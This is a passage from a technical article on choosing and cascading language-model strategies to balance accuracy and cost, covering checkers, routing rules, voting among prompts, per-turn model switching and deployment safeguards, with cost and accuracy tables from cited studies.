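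How well the confidence signal predicts failures also depends on the subject. On two sets of biology questions, the AUROC for predicting gpt-oss-120b's failures was only 0.58 and 0.61. For Gemma-4-31B, it was 0.86 and 0.73.

### Trying the cheap option first

A cascade needs only the easier of these predictions. It runs the workflow that uses the least compute, checks the answer, and moves to the next workflow if the check fails, so it doesn't have to predict which workflow will help.

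The Argonne results show what a perfect check would be worth. All problems get one attempt, 43.7% go on to self-correction, 20.8% to the planner workflow and 11.8% to deliberation. In thousands of tokens, the average cost is

18.2 + 0.437 × 47.6 + 0.208 × 401.9 + 0.118 × 622.1 ≈ 196.

This cascade would solve 92.4% of the problems, the same as the oracle, with less than a third of the tokens that always deliberating would use. The actual token count would be somewhat higher than this estimate, because the problems that reach the later stages are harder than average and probably take more tokens.

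Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) introduced an early cascade of commercial language models in *FrugalGPT*. They reported that it could match the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. The 98% saving is a best case from a time when model prices differed by a factor of 100.

Most cascades run the next model whenever the latest answer scores below a fixed threshold. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) derives a better rule. At each step, the system compares stopping now with running one, two or more further models. It estimates each plan's expected quality, subtracts its total cost multiplied by a weight λ, and takes the plan with the highest result.

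In their example, a first model has cost 1 unit and its answer has an estimated quality of 0.3. Running a second model would cost 2 more units and raise the expected quality to 0.6. With λ at 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the system continues. With λ at 1, stopping is worth −0.7 and continuing −2.4, so it stops. Both options include the unit already spent, so it doesn't affect the choice.

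Dekoninck and colleagues also combine this rule with routing, so the system can start with any model and skip others. The next table compares five methods by their average accuracy over budgets from the cheapest model's cost to the most expensive model's.

| Test | Random mix of models | Choice before answering | Cascade, fixed threshold | Cascade, new rule | Combined method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
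| SWE-Bench, 10 models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics and code, Qwen models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma models | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 64.8 |

The method with the better information does best. On SWE-Bench, the system checked each answer with the benchmark's own tests, which an operator wouldn't have, so the 13-point gain from cascading is an upper limit. The threshold cascade used the same perfect check and still did worse than a random mix. It could only accept every answer or keep going until one passed, so it ran the whole chain on issues that no model could fix. On mathematics and code, the selector knew which benchmark each question came from, and choosing beforehand did best. On the multiple-choice questions, neither kind of information was good, and the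 combined method gained only 1 to 3 points over the random mix.

### How a poor checker undoes the gain

The expected cost of a cascade from a cheap option to a strong one is c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are their respective costs and a is the share of cheap answers that the checker accepts. The cascade therefore costs less than always using the strong option only if a is greater than c₁/c₂. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that a cascade's accuracy is easy to overestimate, because the strong option answers only the questions that the checker rejected, which are harder than average.

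In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, direct answering uses 1 unit and solves 600, while ReAct uses 4 units and solves 650. The two methods have 500 solved questions in common. A cascade tries direct answering first and runs ReAct if the answer fails a check. With a perfect checker, the cascade solves 75% of the questions, because ReAct solves 150 of the 400 that direct answering gets wrong. The estimate 60% + 40% × 65% = 86% is too high because it applies ReAct's success rate on all questions to those 400.

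The next table shows how the result depends on the checker. The costs leave out the check itself.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Cost per question | Random mix at the same cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 75.0% | 2.60 | 62.7% |
| 90% | 20% | 71.0% | 2.52 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 66.5% | 2.04 | 61.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 68.5% | 3.64 | 64.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 3.00 | 63.3% |

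A checker that accepts half of the wrong answers loses most of the accuracy gain, but it also makes the cascade cheaper, so a cost report can make this look like success. An overly strict checker also loses accuracy, because it sends right answers to ReAct, which gets some of them wrong. A checker that accepts answers at random does worse than the random mix, because the cascade adds the cost of the answers it discards.

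Running code against tests is the most direct check available. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a cascade for writing code runs a later stage only after an earlier one fails a test. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee the code is correct. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice. A program can confirm that all three fields are present and well-formed but still accept the wrong account number.

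Without such a test, the system has to rely on a trained classifier or the model's confidence. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) trains a small classifier on the question, the answer and the answer's length, and escalates if the estimated chance of a right answer is below 50%. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models' stated confidence when they scored educational assessments. Claude Haiku's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.857, and its cascade had no detectable loss. Gemini Lite's AUROC was 0.678, and its cascade had the largest loss. Its confidence took only three values, all near 100%, so a threshold couldn't separate its answers well.

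Another signal is how much a model's answers to the same question differ. Pishehvar and colleagues sampled several answers from a small model, grouped them by meaning, and measured how evenly they were spread over the groups. On GSM8K, this measure predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and using it to choose which questions to escalate beat choosing the same number at random by up to nine points.

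However, sampling can cancel the savings. If the system draws k small-model answers per question and escalates a share r of the questions, it is cheaper than always using the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much as a small-model answer. With ten samples and 30% escalation, that threshold is 14.3. The larger model used on GSM8K was about 12 times the size of the smaller one. If their costs differ by about the same factor, always using the large model would have been cheaper.

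A cascade also can't be more accurate than its strong option unless the cheap one is sometimes right where the strong one is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best cascades kept the cheap judge's answer in at most 14 such cases per test set, because the cheap and strong judges tended to make the same mistakes. According to the model in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), repeated checks by a verifier that can't detect certain errors can eventually lower accuracy, because each round rejects some right answers while those errors keep passing.

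### Running several strategies and combining the answers

A system can run all the strategies and combine the results instead of trying them in order. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) did this with four prompts for logic puzzles. One prompt tells the model to assume a statement is true and look for contradictions, and another tells it to build a chain of deductions. The puzzles were 2,400 TruthQuest questions about who is lying and 1,000 ZebraLogic questions about who lives in which house.

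They compared several ways to pick the final answer:

- majority vote;
- minimum entropy, which takes the answer whose words the model was least uncertain about while writing;
- a verifier, in which a model reads each solution in pieces of about 100 words and gives the probability that the reasoning is correct so far;
- majority vote with a tie-break, either by the verifier or by the probability of the answer.

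| Puzzles and model | Best single prompt | Majority vote | Minimum entropy | Verifier | Vote, then probability | Vote, then verifier | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthQuest, Phi-4 | 49.0% | 54.9% | 48.8% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 55.8% | 82.9% |
| TruthQuest, R1-Distill | 63.4% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| ZebraLogic, Phi-4 | 27.3% | 27.9% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 37.7% |
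| ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 36.4% |

The best rule differs in every row, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing which will work best. The two combined rules are the safest, as they beat the best single prompt in all four rows. Using R1-Distill as the verifier gained 10.7 points on its own answers but made Phi-4's TruthQuest results worse than those of the best single prompt.

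Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier helps mainly on easier puzzles. Their results support this for Phi-4 on ZebraLogic, but not for R1-Distill on TruthQuest, where the verifier's lead over the best single prompt stayed between 9 and 10 points as the puzzles grew from three characters to six.

It's also unclear how much the four strategies contributed, because the comparison doesn't include voting over four runs of a single prompt. Such voting might have improved accuracy as much, since the prompts had nearly equal accuracy and the models picked words partly at random.

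### Choosing between two finished solutions

Voting needs at least three answers, but a model can choose between two by reading both solutions. In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a model solved each problem once by chain of thought and once by writing code. If the answers agreed, the system returned that answer; otherwise, the model read both solutions, picked one and explained why.

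On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 94.6% with chain of thought, 94.0% with code and 95.6% when it chose between the two solutions. When exactly one solution was right, it picked that one 72.6% of the time. It needed to do so about 55% of the time to match the accuracy of always using chain of thought. The older model Codex scored 71.5% with code and 74.7% when it chose between solutions, and it picked correctly 75% of the time.

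Codex's gain depended on the order of the options, though. It chose the chain-of-thought solution 17% of the time when that solution came second, but 72% when it came first. With chain of thought first, its accuracy was 69.9%, lower than when it always used code. An operator can test for this bias by asking again with the order reversed.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two chains of thought that differed only in how randomly ChatGPT chose its words. The oracle gap was 7.5 points, close to the 8.6 points for chain of thought and code, so most of the gap between two different strategies may come from repeated attempts. But ChatGPT picked the right solution only 52% of the time from two chains of thought and gained nothing, while it picked correctly 60% of the time from one chain of thought and one program and gained 1.8 points. Different strategies lead to different kinds of mistake,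 which probably makes the wrong solution easier to spot.

The method can also make voting cheaper. The table gives ChatGPT's results on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, at 2023 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote over 15 chains of thought | 87.4% | $34 |
| Vote over 5 rounds of solving both ways and picking | 88.2% | $29 |
| Vote over 80 chains of thought | 88.2% | $180 |
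| Vote over 15 rounds of solving both ways and picking | 89.2% | $88 |

Zhao and colleagues point to the saving over 80 chains, but accuracy had stopped rising well before 80. Compared with 15 chains, the five rounds answered about 11 more questions correctly, a gain of 0.8 percentage points, and cost 13% less.

The costs change when one strategy is much more expensive than the other. In the 1,000-question example, running both direct answering and ReAct costs 5 units per question. Suppose choosing between two different answers costs another unit, and the answers differ on the 250 questions that only one strategy solves and the 250 that neither solves. The average total is then 5.5 units per question. For comparison, the third row shows a selector that sees only the question and picks the cheapest suitable strategy 70% of the time in every group.

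| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always direct answering | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| Always ReAct | 65.0% | 4.00 |
| Choose from the question, 70% correct | 67.5% | 2.08 |
| Direct answering first, then ReAct if a fairly good check fails | 71.0% | 2.52 |
| Run both and pick, 70% correct | 67.5% | 5.50 |
| Run both and pick, 85% correct | 71.3% | 5.50 |

Running both costs more than twice as much as the cascade, and the model has to pick correctly about 85% of the time to match the cascade's accuracy. The cascade in this table uses the second checker from the earlier table, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Running both makes more sense when both strategies are cheap, as with chain of thought and code, or when users can't wait for two attempts in sequence.

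### Choosing again at every turn

When an agent works over many turns, a selector gets new information after each one, such as tool results and error messages. Two systems from 2026 use this information to choose a model for every turn. They switch models rather than strategies, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing strategies.

*Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RIVET, which estimates, for each model, the chance that the whole task will succeed, minus a penalty for the remaining cost. It learns these estimates from recorded tasks, where only the final result shows whether earlier choices were good. During training, a second predictor also uses each model's response, which makes the result easier to predict and improves the part of the network that both predictors share.

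RIVET solved 87.9% of 141 test tasks, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best fixed model, solved 84.4%, a difference of five tasks. RIVET also cost 80% less. Avengers-Pro, the best-value router that chose once per task, solved three fewer tasks than RIVET and cost a third less. On three benchmarks with other kinds of questions, RIVET scored 0.6 to 4.5 points lower than DeepSeek V4-Pro and cost 81% to 91% less.

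Yan and colleagues tested whether RIVET's switching between models helped. RIVET switched models in 59 tasks and solved 50 of them, compared with 43 when they made it keep the first model throughout. It kept one model in 46 other tasks and solved 38. Forcing a switch at the second turn raised this to 39 and increased the cost by 43%. Switching therefore helped mainly in the tasks where the selector had predicted it would.

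The second system, *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also learns from recorded tasks. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory with scores from −100 to 100, it averaged 53.8, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5, and cost 59% less. A random mix of GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-OSS-120B would average about 35 at the same cost as MTRouter. On HLE's expert-level questions, MTRouter cost 43% less than GPT-5. Its accuracy was 26.0% and GPT-5's was 25.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

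MTRouter switched models less often than Router-R1, an earlier system that also chooses a model at each turn. On ScienceWorld, it switched about 5 times in a successful task, compared with about 20 for Router-R1. After an error, it kept the same model 90% of the time, compared with 38% for Router-R1, and it was more likely to recover on the next turn. An error message often shows the current model how to fix its mistake. Switching also adds cost, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and a new model has to process the whole history from the start.

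### Safeguards for deployment

The simplest protection against wrong choices is to default to the best fixed option within the budget and depart from it only when there is evidence for doing so. Comparing a selector with a weak default can make a poor selector look useful. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a selector on the text and subject of the mathematics problems. It solved 66.7% of 628 test problems, almost 10 percentage points more than a single attempt, and used about 152,000 tokens per problem. Always using self-correction solved 78.8% of the full set with about 48,000 tokens per problem.

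The selector should also switch only when it predicts a clear gain. Suppose the true gain from switching is zero and the selector's predictions are typically off by 10 points in either direction. It will predict a positive gain half the time. If it switches only when the predicted gain is above 20 points, it will switch needlessly about 2% of the time, but it will also miss most gains smaller than 20 points.

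The decision to escalate should depend on how much the expensive model is expected to improve the answer, not on how well the cheap option is expected to do. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with two kinds of request. The expensive model raises expected quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A rule that escalates everything below 0.80 would escalate the first kind, for a gain of 0.01, but not the second, where the gain would be 0.19.

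Probabilities that are right on average don't guarantee a useful selector either. If a cheap model is right 90% of the time and the selector predicts 90% for every question, its predictions are right on average but don't identify which questions the cheap model will get wrong. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that, with a strong model that is right 99% of the time, such a selector would have to send 89% of questions to the strong model to reach 98% accuracy. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about a tenth of the cost of always using it.

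Sometimes a system should not answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −w and abstaining scores 0, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is 80% when w is 4. Abstaining is safer after an attempt than before one. At least one workflow solved about three quarters of the problems where gpt-oss-120b had estimated its chance of success at under 20% before starting, though there were only 29 such problems.

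Pishehvar and colleagues recommend comparing an oracle with always using the large model before building a selector, and abandoning the project if the difference is small. They also recommend comparing any signal with a simple estimate of difficulty. On a synthetic arithmetic test, their self-disagreement signal looked strong, but a rule based on the number of digits and operations did equally well without calling a model.

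The final test should use new questions and compare the selector with both the best fixed option and a random mix at the same cost. The operator should also check each important group of questions, because averages can hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but fails every question about drug interactions, and it would pass a test that measured only overall accuracy. In a cascade, the operator should keep monitoring the share of answers the checker accepts, because if it falls, the cascade can become more expensive than the strong option alone.

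Results on familiar questions can be especially misleading when a selector relies on past outcomes. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a lightweight method that looks up how models did on similar earlier questions. Its AUROC was 0.908 on a dataset where similarly worded questions were similarly difficult. They predicted that it would fail on a dataset without that pattern, and its AUROC there was 0.518.
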